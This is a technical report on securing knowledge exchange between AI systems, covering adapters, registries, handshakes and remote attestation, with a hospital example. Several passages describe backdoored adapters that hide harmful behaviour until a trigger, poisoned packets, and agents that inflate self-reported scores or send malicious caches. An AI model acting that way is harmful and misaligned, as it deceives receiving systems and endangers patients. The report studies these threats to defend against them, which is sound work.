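# Security of knowledge exchange between AI systems: registration, handshakes, packet checks and traffic monitoring

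## What AI systems pass to each other and how an exchange can go wrong

In a knowledge exchange, one AI system sends something it has learned to another, which can then use it without repeating the learning. For example, a hospital might use a language model to pick out drugs, tests and diagnoses from doctors' notes. It has few labelled notes of its own, and privacy rules prevent it from using other hospitals' notes. A second hospital can train the same model on its own notes and send only a small file of added weights, called an adapter. The first hospital loads the adapter onto its copy of the model without receiving any patient records. For the exchange to be secure, the first hospital must be able to establish where the file came from, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether it will do harm once loaded.

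The gain from such an exchange can be large. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained adapters on three collections of clinical notes, which stood in for three hospitals, and had a central server combine them. They then tested a model with the combined adapter on notes from the Yale New Haven Health System, which took no part in the training. The model scored 0.397 without the adapter and 0.730 with it, on a scale where 1 means that it found every medical term exactly and invented none. The test was small (291 sentences from four patient records), but a hospital in Yale New Haven's position would have good reason to accept the adapter file.

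In this report, a packet is any learned component, such as an adapter, that one AI system sends to another. The sender is the system that offers the packet, and the receiver is the system that takes it in. Each system has an organisation that is responsible for it.

### Systems that learn separately and share

Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021) reported that DARPA, the US military's research agency, was offering up to $1 million per proposal for "Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning", or ShELL. A lifelong learning system keeps learning new tasks after deployment without losing the old ones. In ShELL, many such systems in different places also pass on what they learn to each other.

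*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early account of knowledge exchange between AI systems. It describes a network without a central authority, in which each agent learns from its own data and requests knowledge from others when a task requires it. In one example, on network defence, a single machine encounters a new attack, works out a response and sends it to all the others. The paper also sets out what agents could share and the drawbacks of each option.

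| What agents share | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Data: labelled or unlabelled examples, or records of states, actions and rewards | Works whatever model the receiver runs | Much bandwidth and memory for items such as images; little privacy |
| Context: which tasks an agent is learning or can solve, and how well | Helps others find relevant knowledge among many tasks | Agents must obtain or infer a label for each task |
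| Model parameters | Pack what a large amount of data taught into a compact set of numbers | Generally fit only receivers with the same kind of model |
| Model components, such as adapters | Much smaller than the whole model | Receiver needs the same base model or a compatible one |
| Symbols | Carry much information in little traffic | Agents need a common language first |
| Learning algorithms | Pass on a way of learning that an earlier search found | Heavy computation before anything can be sent |

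All of this assumed that the agents had no hostile motives. Agents in the collective share knowledge, Soltoggio and colleagues wrote, "not to deceive or undermine the performance of other agents". Most of the experimental work makes the same assumption without stating it. The assumption was reasonable for testing whether sharing helps at all, but it has to be dropped once the agents belong to different organisations.

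Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, spread 102 image-recognition tasks over a population of agents that shared the same frozen core. Each agent learned its share of the tasks, then broadcast a small module for each one, along with summary statistics or a few training images, so that every agent could eventually do every task. One bad module would reach the entire population the same way.

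In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025), the receiving agent chooses which peers to request knowledge from. The agents can run anywhere on the internet and keep a list of each other's network addresses. An agent broadcasts a numerical description of its current task and its score, and its peers reply with theirs. It then requests a mask, a pattern that selects which parts of a common neural network to use, from each peer whose task is similar enough and whose score is higher than its own. On 28 navigation tasks, agents that exchanged masks failed 2 on average, compared with 18 for agents that worked alone.

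But each peer reports its own score. A peer that sent a plausible task description and an inflated score would get its mask selected, and the selection step would not detect the inflation. The receiver then tunes how much weight each mask gets, which should push a useless mask's weight towards zero. A mask that helps with the task but also carries hidden behaviour would probably keep its weight. The agent later merges the borrowed masks into its own and no longer stores them separately. Nath and colleagues list harmful policies, poisoning and the extraction of policies by outsiders among the risks, and leave the safeguards to later work.

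Hospital research also assumes that contributors can be trusted. *LoRAccord* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges the adapters of several data holders into one. With ten simulated skin-imaging sites, the merged adapter was 8.0 percentage points more accurate than the best single site's. The method sets the strength of the merge by how often the merged model agrees with each contributed adapter. This works well if the contributors are competent and honest, but the method still rewards agreement with a contributor that is neither.

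Near the end of their paper, Soltoggio and colleagues warned that knowledge from other agents might be wrong or designed to deceive, and that the speed of automatic sharing could make the consequences worse. They suggested sharing only within a closed group of trusted agents or, better in their view, testing knowledge before using it.

### The kinds of packet

The largest packet is a complete set of model weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB. Anyone who has the file can run the model, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading through the numbers.

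Adapters are far smaller, and the reason lies in a piece of linear algebra that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced under the name low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. A matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns turns an input *x* into an output *h* = W₀*x*. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changes every entry of W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

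*h* = W₀*x* + BA*x*

Here B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is a small number the trainer picks. Only A and B change during training. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first.

Suppose *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and the rank is 16. Then A and B together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 values, while W₀ holds 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million. If the trainer adapts 128 such matrices, the whole adapter has about 16.8 million values, as many as one of the matrices it modifies. At 16 bits per value, it takes up about 34 MB, roughly 1/480 of the 16 GB model. Real adapters vary in size with the rank and the choice of matrices. The hospital adapters of Li, Chen and colleagues had 41,943,040 values, on a model with 8,030,261,248. Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 to cut a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB.

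The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, so an adapter of only 34 MB can shift the output of all 128 matrices for any input. The adapter is as hard for a person to read as the full weights. The receiver may also add BA into W₀, which saves computation when the model runs. The adapter is then no longer a separate part of the model, and removing it requires a copy of the original adapter or of the unmodified base model.

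An update is one packet in a series. In federated learning, several participants train one model together while each keeps its own data. They train locally, send their changed parameters to a central server, receive a combined version and repeat the process. Sending all the parameters of that 8-billion-weight hospital model would have taken 29.92 GB per site per round at 32 bits per value, so Li, Chen and colleagues sent only adapters. Updates are as unreadable as weights, and the server combines each one with the others as soon as it arrives.

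Training data can also transfer what a model has learned. In distillation, one model produces outputs and another trains on them. The two models can have different architectures, whereas most weight files require a matching one. A dataset may range from a few kilobytes to terabytes. A person can read individual examples but could hardly read millions, and reading an example does not show what a model will learn from it.

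Skills and memories consist mostly of text. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced skills as folders that an AI agent finds and loads when a task needs them, and the company made the format an open standard in December 2025. According to the Agent Skills documentation, a skill requires only a text file with a name, a description and instructions, while scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. A skill can be as short as a page, which a person can read in full, but the agent will follow its instructions and may run its code.

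Memories record what an agent has experienced. *FLEX* (2025) passes a library of such experience from one agent to another as a plug-in module, without retraining the agent that receives it. *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system of agents that play Minecraft for 30 simulated days at a stretch, keeps each agent's private memories separate from the experience and executable skills that the group shares. What one group had learned also helped a new group that ran on a different base model, a transfer that would not have been possible with an adapter.

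A KV (key-value) cache is the internal state that a language model builds up while it reads a text. Normally it stays in the memory of one machine. If a model sends it to another, the receiver can carry on as though it had read the text itself (*Beyond tokens*, 2026). Caches are large for what they convey. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) measured an average of about 279 MB per worked example in a team of cooperating models. Caches are also opaque, because they hold what the model read "in digested form instead of in words" (*Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, 2026), and another model can use them only within narrow limits.

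### Fingerprints, signatures and hidden behaviour

Most checks on a packet start from a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight among 8 billion changes the hash. A hash alone proves little, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the published hash as well.

A digital signature closes that gap. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025), which deals with the authentication of models and datasets, describes the usual process, in which software hashes the file and then signs the hash. The receiver still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the receiver already trusts, that a given key belongs to a given organisation.

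A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job with a single secret key that sender and receiver share. It is fast and suits a live connection. But either the sender or the receiver could have produced the code, so it cannot prove to a third party which of them made the packet.

None of these tools checks what a packet does, so they can miss a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, sets it off. For example, an adapter for clinical notes might have a matching hash and a valid signature and pass every test, yet leave out drug allergies whenever a certain phrase appears.

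### Four questions and four sources of failure

A receiver therefore has to check separately who sent the packet, whether it arrived unaltered and whether it is harmful. A fourth question, what is leaving the system, is easy to forget because it concerns the sender as much as the receiver.

A packet can come from more than one organisation. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that one organisation may create a base model and another fine-tune it, and that a running system may combine several models and adapters. A signature from the last organisation in the chain identifies only that organisation, so the receiver still has to find out who did the earlier work. Registries and provenance records exist largely for that purpose.

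A system can leak private information even if it never shares its raw data. Li, Chen and colleagues added random noise to their adapters to protect privacy. A little noise barely lowered the scores, and the strongest setting lowered them by about 5%. A cache is more exposed, because a model computes it directly from a text. *KVShareArena* (2026) notes that a cache may reveal that text to anyone who can read or probe it, and that response times alone can hint at what another user has sent. Requests for knowledge also reveal information, because an agent may describe its task when it asks for help, as the agents of Nath and colleagues do when they broadcast a request.

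The useful check depends on how the exchange went wrong. When the sender is dishonest, its identity is real and the packet arrives unaltered, so certificate and signature checks pass. Only examining the content can stop such a packet, although a verified identity gives the receiver someone to hold to account afterwards.

An honest sender may have been the victim of an intruder. Model repositories are attractive targets because one planted file reaches everyone who downloads it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list replacing a model with malware and training on poisoned data among the risks of openly shared models, and report that real attacks have already exploited some of the risks they describe. A signature check will fail, and so protect the receiver, if the intruder swapped the file after the sender signed it, but it will pass if the intruder reached the training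 data or the signing key.

Cryptography works best against an attacker on the path between two honest parties, because any change to the packet breaks the signature or the MAC. Brito and Baquero note that a MAC protects against someone who modifies a cache after the sender has handed it over, but not against a compromised sender that produces a malicious cache.

Some failures involve no attacker. Li, Chen and colleagues cite a model for predicting hospital admissions that lost more than 20% of its accuracy on patients from outside the hospital that had tuned it. Other transfers go well. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, a model tuned on records from New York University's hospitals predicted readmissions at a Boston hospital almost as well as one tuned on the Boston records. The sender may be unable to tell which will happen, because it has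 no data on the receiver's patients, so the receiving hospital has to test the adapter on its own notes even when it trusts the sender completely.

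## Registering the systems that exchange and the packets they offer

A receiver can find out whose key signed a packet by consulting a registry, which is a directory of systems or packets that records who controls them and how to verify them. In the hospital example, the first hospital would look up the second, get its public key and the adapter's hash, and check the file against both.

Several groups have built or proposed registries for AI agents, but none has become the standard. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five. The designs differ most in who runs the registry and how much it checks, while the registration steps are broadly similar.

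### How a system gets into a registry and out again

An applicant first proves that it controls the name or key it wants to register. For an internet domain, the registry can issue a random string and ask the applicant to publish it in the domain's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names. Only someone who controls the domain can do that. For a key, the applicant signs a random number the registry has just sent, which shows that it holds the matching private key.

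Neither proof establishes who the applicant is. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DNS* that a website's certificate proves only ownership of a domain, which anyone can buy for a few dollars. The next step therefore ties the key to an organisation that others can hold to account. An authority checks that the organisation exists and that the applicant acts for it, then issues a certificate for the key.

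Registration is still poorly developed for AI systems. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, the foundation that manages the codes identifying companies in financial markets, among the bodies building ways to verify agents. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that, according to the official Doug Cossa, US agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

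Each system also needs its own key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that shared credentials undermine accountability, which depends on verifying the identity and permissions of whoever attempts a transaction. If five of a hospital's agents share one signing key, a bad packet can be traced to the hospital but not to the agent that produced it.

A key for each program may still not be specific enough. Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that internet standards work has often failed to distinguish the identity of a program from that of one running copy. An organisation may run hundreds of copies of an agent, and an intruder may control only one. If each copy has a separate, short-lived credential, the organisation can cut off the compromised copy and leave the others running.

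The registry then publishes the record. The NANDA index, which Raskar and colleagues propose, splits the record in two. The index holds at most 120 bytes per agent, mainly an identifier and pointers to a longer document called AgentFacts. AgentFacts lists the agent's capabilities and current network addresses, and the agent's owner can update it without changing the index.

Every record should have an expiry date, after which receivers stop trusting it unless the owner renews it. The registry has reason to repeat its original checks at each renewal, because the domain may have changed hands or the organisation may have closed.

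Revocation is for problems that cannot wait for a credential to expire, such as a stolen key. The registry marks the key as untrusted, and every receiver has to get that notice. Raskar and colleagues aim for revocation in under a second, using credentials that last less than five minutes. A receiver that checked the list of revoked credentials at every use might learn of a theft that fast, but one that waited for the credential to expire could keep accepting it for almost five minutes. Short lifetimes also achieve little if the thief has the key used to obtain new credentials.

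A revocation notice is more useful if it gives the date the key stopped being safe. The owner may have signed good packets for years before the key was stolen, and without a date receivers would have to distrust them all. But a thief can put an earlier date on a packet, so the notice's date helps only if there is an independent record of when each packet was signed. Revoking an identity also does not remove its packets from systems that have already loaded them.

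### What a useful record contains

In February 2026, NIST was still asking what metadata an agent's identity requires, in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

A record for a packet has to cover more than identity. The one for the second hospital's adapter might look like this:

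| Entry | Example | Use to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The second hospital's own registry entry | Find the public key and someone to contact |
| Base model | Name, version and hash of the model the adapter modifies | Confirm that the adapter fits the local copy |
| Version and hash | Version 3, with its fingerprint | Detect an altered or outdated file |
| Licence | Clinical use allowed, resale forbidden | Stay within the terms |
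| Training sources | Discharge notes from 2019 to 2024 | Judge how closely those patients resemble its own |
| Parent packets | Two earlier adapters that the sender merged | Trace a fault to its origin |

Software developers already use a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and where they came from. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends this list to AI systems. gClouds' *Agent Network System (ANS)*, a proposed registry design, defines an AIBOM as a structured record of an agent's components, including models, datasets and training processes.

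The entry for parent packets matters most when a packet turns out to be faulty. Suppose a third hospital merged the second hospital's adapter with one of its own and passed on the result. If the second hospital later found that some of its training notes were corrupt, it could find the merged version by searching for every record that names its adapter as a parent. Comparing hashes would not reveal the connection, because the merged file has a different hash.

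The receiver can verify only part of such a record. It can compute the hashes of the adapter and the base model, but it cannot confirm from the weights that the training notes came from 2019 to 2024 or that the list of sources is complete. The sender may not have complete information either, because it probably downloaded the base model from a company that never published its training data. A signature on an AIBOM identifies who made its claims but does not show that they are true.

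System records in the AGNTCY directory, one of the designs Singh and colleagues compare, separate what an agent can do from what it needs to do it, such as particular models, tools and data sources. Recording a system that learns from others is more complicated, because each packet it absorbs changes what it does. If its record includes a hash of its weights, that hash is out of date after the first merge. The organisation has to publish a new version after each merge or leave the weights out of the record.

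Existing registries mostly describe agents. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) argues that they leave out tools, skills and other components. The three researchers are promoting their own registry, so they have an interest in finding this gap, but it is a real gap for knowledge exchange because a record that identifies the second hospital's agent does not identify the adapter the agent sends.

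### The main designs

Two of the designs belong to widely used agent protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to outside tools and data, and its registry lists the servers that provide them. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents give each other tasks. Each A2A agent is described in an "agent card", which the agent's operator can publish at a standard location on the operator's website.

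The table follows Singh and colleagues for MCP, A2A, AGNTCY and Microsoft Entra Agent ID as they stood in 2025, Goenka and colleagues for the Agent Name Service, and Raskar and colleagues for NANDA. The entries in the last column follow partly from how each design stores and distributes its records.

| Design | Who runs it | How it establishes identity and protects records | How a withdrawal takes effect |
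|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | One central service | Login through the code-hosting site GitHub, plus a DNS proof for domain-based names | When applications next refresh their stored copies |
| A2A agent cards | Each agent's operator | The certificate of the website or server | When the operator changes the card and others fetch it again |
| AGNTCY directory | A network of directory servers | Signed records, each named by its own hash | Other servers may still hold identical copies |
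| Agent Name Service | A directory modelled on DNS | Certificates from recognised authorities | Registrations need renewal |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft, as a managed service for enterprises | The enterprise's own directory and access policies | Through the enterprise's access policies |
| NANDA index | A shared index that links many registries | Signed index entries, and AgentFacts signed as verifiable credentials | In under a second, as a design target |

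The MCP registry checks who publishes a record but holds no code. It relies on package sites such as PyPI and DockerHub to keep the software safe. Applications download the registry's records at intervals and serve their users from a stored copy, which lets a small service support millions of people. A withdrawn record can therefore remain visible to an application's users until the application refreshes its copy.

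AGNTCY names each record by its hash, so a receiver can fetch a copy from any server and check that it hasn't changed. This protects against a dishonest server but makes withdrawal harder, because after one server deletes its copy, every other copy still matches the hash and carries a valid signature. To learn that a record has been withdrawn, the receiver has to look for a separate revocation notice.

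Entra Agent ID instead manages agents and their access in one enterprise directory. That probably makes it the easiest place to cut off a misbehaving agent, at least from the enterprise's own systems. The change doesn't help an outside hospital that has already received the agent's adapter unless someone notifies the hospital.

gClouds' Agent Network System, which shares its initials with the Agent Name Service but is a separate proposal, combines a fast central database with a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold jointly. If the two disagree, a revocation on the blockchain always overrides the database. The design sends urgent changes to the blockchain immediately and puts routine ones in a queue. A revocation that someone filed as routine could therefore take effect late.

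### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's February project concentrated on agents inside an enterprise. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project did not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. This scope leaves out the hardest part of knowledge exchange. Two hospitals, unlike a single enterprise, have no common administrator who can issue and withdraw every credential, so each has to decide whether to accept the other's checks.

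NIST has since followed its questions with principles, published in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. Only the principles that still work without a shared administrator matter for an exchange between hospitals.

### Misleading names and claims

An attacker can impersonate a hospital by registering a domain that differs from the real one by a hyphen. The DNS proof succeeds because the attacker owns the look-alike domain. A check on the legal organisation would expose the difference, but only if the receiver reads the result. The safest course is to obtain the hospital's key or registry identifier once through a trusted route, such as a signed contract, and use that from then on instead of searching by name.

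Singh and colleagues discuss a related problem, Zooko's triangle, which is the difficulty of making names readable, secure and independent of a central authority all at once. A domain name is readable but depends on central bodies. A hash is secure and needs no central authority, but it is hard to remember. AGNTCY attaches readable descriptions to signed hashes, which Singh and colleagues say achieves all three properties. They acknowledge a common criticism that the signing service, Sigstore, still depends on a partly central root of trust. A person can also still mistake a look-alike description for the right one and get a valid hash for the wrong record.

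Abandoned names are more dangerous because receivers already trust them. If a research group closes and its domain lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and pass the same proof of control the group passed. Any system that fetches "the latest version" by name would then load the stranger's packet. The MCP registry links the DNS proof to a GitHub identity, so the buyer would at least have a different account. However, its records point to packages on other sites, where a package name could pass to a new owner without any change to the registry entry.

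Registries can limit the damage by never reissuing a name, or by treating a new key as a new registrant. A simpler defence is for receivers to request a packet by its hash. They then miss genuine updates until someone approves the new hash, a delay that a hospital can probably accept.

Self-declared capabilities are a problem even when the agent's name is correct. A registry that published self-reported scores, like those in Nath and colleagues' agent network, would spread them more widely. Raskar and colleagues want outside issuers, such as companies or industry consortia, to sign claims about what an agent can do. Goenka and colleagues would go further by testing each claimed capability and storing proof of the result on a blockchain.

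Both are better than self-description, but a test result applies only to the version tested. The blockchain can show that nobody altered the result afterwards, but not that the test was any good. A test of ordinary performance would also miss a backdoor.

### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party registers under many identities to gain more influence than it should have. Every identity has a real key and can produce valid signatures, so cryptographic checks do not detect the attack. The attack causes damage through any procedure that counts participants.

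Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and a server averages their updates with equal weight. If an attacker registers *s* false participants, its share of the average is *s*/(10 + *s*), so ten false participants give it half. If the server knew that all ten belonged to one organisation and gave each organisation equal weight, the attacker's share would fall to 1/11, or about 9%. False identities can also distort reputation. ERC-8004, a blockchain-based design that Goenka and colleagues describe, includes a registry for feedback on agents, and a party with a hundred identities could give itself a hundred positive reviews unless something prevented it.

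The obvious defence is to require identities that are hard to obtain. An email address is free and a domain costs little, but registering a company takes paperwork, and the company can usually be traced to a person. An attacker can still get past the check with shell companies, though each vote then costs more. A closed group of hospitals has an easier task because its members know one another and can vet each applicant.

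Counting organisations means linking their agents, which reduces privacy. Flanagan worries that identifiers could let different services connect a person's activities across unrelated settings. For instance, an observer who could link a hospital's requests for adapters on a rare disease might learn something about its patients. Flanagan observes that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A registry could similarly confirm that two participants belong to different organisations without naming either.

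To help keep lookups private, NANDA lets an agent publish a second copy of its details with a third party, so that the agent does not see who consults them. Raskar and colleagues estimate that this adds 30 to 60 milliseconds to a lookup, and they rate the privacy part of the design as only partly complete.

### Central and federated registries

Whoever runs a central registry can refuse entry, charge for it or remove a competitor. gClouds adds that such a directory can become a single point of failure and lock its users into one company's products. A small hospital excluded from the only registry that others consult would be shut out of the exchange, however good its adapters were.

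A federated system spreads that power over many registries that recognise one another. Raskar and colleagues describe NANDA as a quilt, in which a company can list its agents directly in the shared index or keep them in its own registry and have the index point there. gClouds lets two companies with separate registries choose which records to share. A hospital network could admit members by its own medical standards and still be visible to outsiders.

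But under federation, someone still has to decide which registries the others recognise, and a receiver that accepts them all is only as safe as the most careless one. An attacker whom one registry rejects can apply to another, or register with several and appear to be a different party in each. Raskar and colleagues also concede that the index will have poorer information about agents that companies control tightly.

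A central registry's clearest advantage is in revocation. It can withdraw an identity in one place, whereas a federation has to pass the notice between registries that may be slow or offline. A hospital could reasonably accept that delay when looking for new partners, but still check directly with the issuing registry before loading anything into a model used to treat patients.

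## The handshake before a transfer

A registry record gives a receiver the key it should expect from a sender. A handshake then shows whether the machine that answers holds that key, and lets the two systems agree on terms before they exchange any packets.

No deployed standard covers the whole handshake for a packet. The core comes from Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web connections. Much of the rest exists only as proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

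### One handshake, message by message

Suppose Alder, the first hospital's system, wants the adapter for clinical notes from Birch, the second hospital's system. To get it, Alder looks up Birch's address and certificate authority in the registry. If it took the address from an unverified source, it might reach an impostor. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called *shadowing*, in which a fake agent card copies a trusted one and changes only the address.

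Alder opens the connection with a "hello" message that contains a fresh random number and its half of a key exchange, and Birch replies with its own. Alder picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, where *g* is a public value. Birch picks *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Each raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number, so both get *g*ˣʸ, from which they derive their encryption keys. Nobody can feasibly work back from *g*ˣ to *x*, so an eavesdropper cannot find the shared value. Without this step, anyone on the network path between them could read the adapter.

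The random numbers protect against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine exchange and sends it again later. Birch later signs a record of the handshake that includes both numbers. A signature from an earlier handshake covers different numbers, so it fails the check. Each system contributes its own number because neither can be sure that the other's is new. Without new numbers, an attacker could replay Birch's old answers, perhaps along with an adapter that Birch has since withdrawn.

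Birch then sends its certificate and asks for Alder's. On an ordinary website only the server sends a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. Each checks that an authority it trusts issued the other's certificate and has not revoked it. Without Birch's certificate, Alder could load a stranger's adapter into a clinical model, and without Alder's, Birch could give an adapter trained on patient records to anyone who asked.

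Certificates are public, so an impostor can send a copy of Birch's. Each system therefore uses its private key, which an impostor does not have, to sign the record of the messages so far. Each also sends a MAC of the exchange, made with the new shared keys. If an attacker had altered an early message, such as by deleting Alder's request for attestation, the two systems' records would differ and the handshake would fail.

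Alder now knows whose key Birch holds, but an intruder may have replaced the software that uses the key. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) notes that authentication gives no assurance about the integrity of the other side's software and hardware. Birch therefore sends attestation evidence. It may also ask for Alder's in return, for example to check that Alder's software stops anyone from copying the adapter out.

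The two systems then agree the terms of the transfer:

| Term | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Packet type | One adapter, containing weights and no code | Alder receives a kind of file that its checks do not cover |
| Base model | Name, version and hash | The adapter loads but gives poor results |
| Permitted use | Reading clinical notes; no resale or passing on | Alder breaks a licence or a promise to patients without knowing it |
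| Logging | Both keep the adapter's hash, the time and each other's identity | Birch cannot tell whom to warn if the adapter proves faulty |

Alder and Birch must have exactly the same base model. If Alder has a later version, the matrices may still have the same dimensions, so the adapter loads without an error even though Birch trained it for the earlier weights.

Both systems should sign the agreed terms, because a MAC would not prove to a court or regulator what either hospital had accepted.

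Finally, Birch opens the session by giving Alder an access token, a string that permits it to download this one adapter. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, recommend that tokens last minutes to hours and prohibit reusing them for unrelated work unless a policy allows it. Without such limits, someone who stole one token could download every adapter that Birch offers. If a system cannot reach the service that lists revoked credentials, King and colleagues suggest refusing the connection where the stakes are high, which is probably right for a hospital.

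### How remote attestation works

Attestation evidence usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine. The isolation is meant to hold even against the machine's administrator.

As the TEE starts, it hashes the software it loads, and these hashes are called the measurements. Files that this software opens later, such as Birch's adapter, are not included in the measurements unless the software adds them.

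The TEE signs the measurements with an attestation key, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that key. A verifier, a service that Alder trusts, then checks the signature and the state of the chip, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

Birch's hospital could supply the hashes for that list, one for each release of its software, but Alder's hospital would need some reason to trust those releases, such as a review of the source code. Otherwise a match shows only that Birch is running what its hospital intended. Even if the source code has been reviewed, a developer's tools can introduce malicious code while building the program. *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) therefore proposes that some agents' certificates record exactly which source code and components went into the build.

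The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, Alder forwards Birch's evidence to the verifier and waits for a result. In the passport model, Birch gets a signed result in advance and shows it to each receiver. A passport saves time and keeps the verifier from learning which receivers Birch deals with. But it may be out of date, because an intruder could have changed Birch's software after the verifier signed the result.

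### Tying the evidence to the connection

Genuine evidence is useless if it comes from the wrong machine. An attacker could run altered software on one machine, obtain evidence from an unaltered one and relay it to Alder. The evidence therefore has to include something unique to this connection.

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose sending the evidence inside the TLS handshake, along with the certificate. The TEE includes a value called a binder in what it signs. Leaving out some fixed labels, Birch's binder is:

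base = F(0, H(both hello messages))

binder = F(base, H(Birch's public key))

H is a hash function, and F is a one-way function that TLS already uses to derive keys. Alder saw the same hello messages and has Birch's public key from the certificate, so it can calculate the binder itself. If the result differs from the signed value, Alder ends the handshake. Alder therefore rejects evidence from an earlier connection, which had different random numbers in its hello messages, and evidence made for another machine's public key.

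This works only if Birch's private key was created inside the TEE and never leaves it. In many deployments, the TLS software runs outside the TEE, where an intruder could ask the TEE to sign any binder. Sheffer and colleagues want the TEE to check the binder against its own key before signing. Some TEEs add whatever value they receive, so they would need an extra software layer to make the check.

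Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, argue that the binder still does not prevent relaying. The binder depends on the hello messages and a public key, none of which is a secret shared only by the two ends of the connection. They helped to report a flaw in Ultraviolet's Cocos AI that let an attacker who had extracted a connection's temporary TLS keys relay evidence from a different machine. Its severity score was 7.5 out of 10. According to Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, the finding also applied to Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a demonstration by an industry consortium.

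Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, to show that seven ways of binding evidence inside a handshake are insecure. The formula above is not one of the seven, and their only argument against it is the short one about the missing secret. They also have a stake in the dispute, because they found the flaw and advocate another design. But several of the affected vendors have acknowledged the problem, and the group behind the TLS proposal withdrew its earlier draft in July 2026. Sheffer and colleagues accept that the new design still needs formal validation.

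The alternative is to send the evidence just after the handshake, when both systems have secret keys they can tie it to. They can also repeat the check during a long session. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) compares the options. For a transfer like Alder's, the later check has little downside, because Alder can refuse to discuss terms or accept a packet until the check passes.

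### Weaknesses in the hardware

Attestation also depends on the chip keeping its attestation key secret. Researchers have repeatedly broken TEE protections by exploiting firmware flaws, observing side effects such as timing, and tampering with memory or tapping its connection to the processor. An attacker who extracts an attestation key can sign measurements for software that is not running, and the verifier would see a genuine manufacturer's key and approved values.

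Physical attacks matter here because the sender often owns the machine. Birch's hospital, or the cloud company that hosts Birch, could open the server and work on it for as long as it liked. Sardar and colleagues compare relaying, which scores 7.5, with hardware flaws, where the available scores range from 2.5 to 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links. But two of the attacks they list, WireTap and TEE.fail, have no score, which makes the comparison less clear. Both attacks require physical access, which an untrustworthy sender has.

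A verifier can reject chips with outdated firmware, but patches do little to stop someone tapping the memory. Sheffer and colleagues recommend using attestation together with ordinary certificates, so that breaking a chip is not enough to impersonate Birch. The receiver could also accept only particular chips, but Sardar and colleagues list as an open question how it would learn the chips' identifiers.

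### What A2A and MCP provide

The two main agent protocols leave most of this handshake to the organisations that use them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists five authentication schemes that an agent card can name: API keys, standard web authentication, the login systems OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, and mutual TLS. An API key is weaker than mutual TLS because it is a secret string that works for anyone who steals it, whereas mutual TLS requires the private key. None of the five schemes includes remote attestation.

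Ghumare describes an unverified agent card as "a URL a stranger chose for you". A card can carry a signature, which shows that nobody has altered it, but Ghumare points out that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the signing key.

A2A can carry files, so Birch could send an adapter through it. The specification has no standard terms for such a transfer, but the hospitals could define an extension that states the base model and permitted use. They would have to mark the extension as required, so that the agent must return an error if a client requests a version it does not support. If the extension is optional, the agent should ignore it and continue, so the adapter could arrive without agreed terms.

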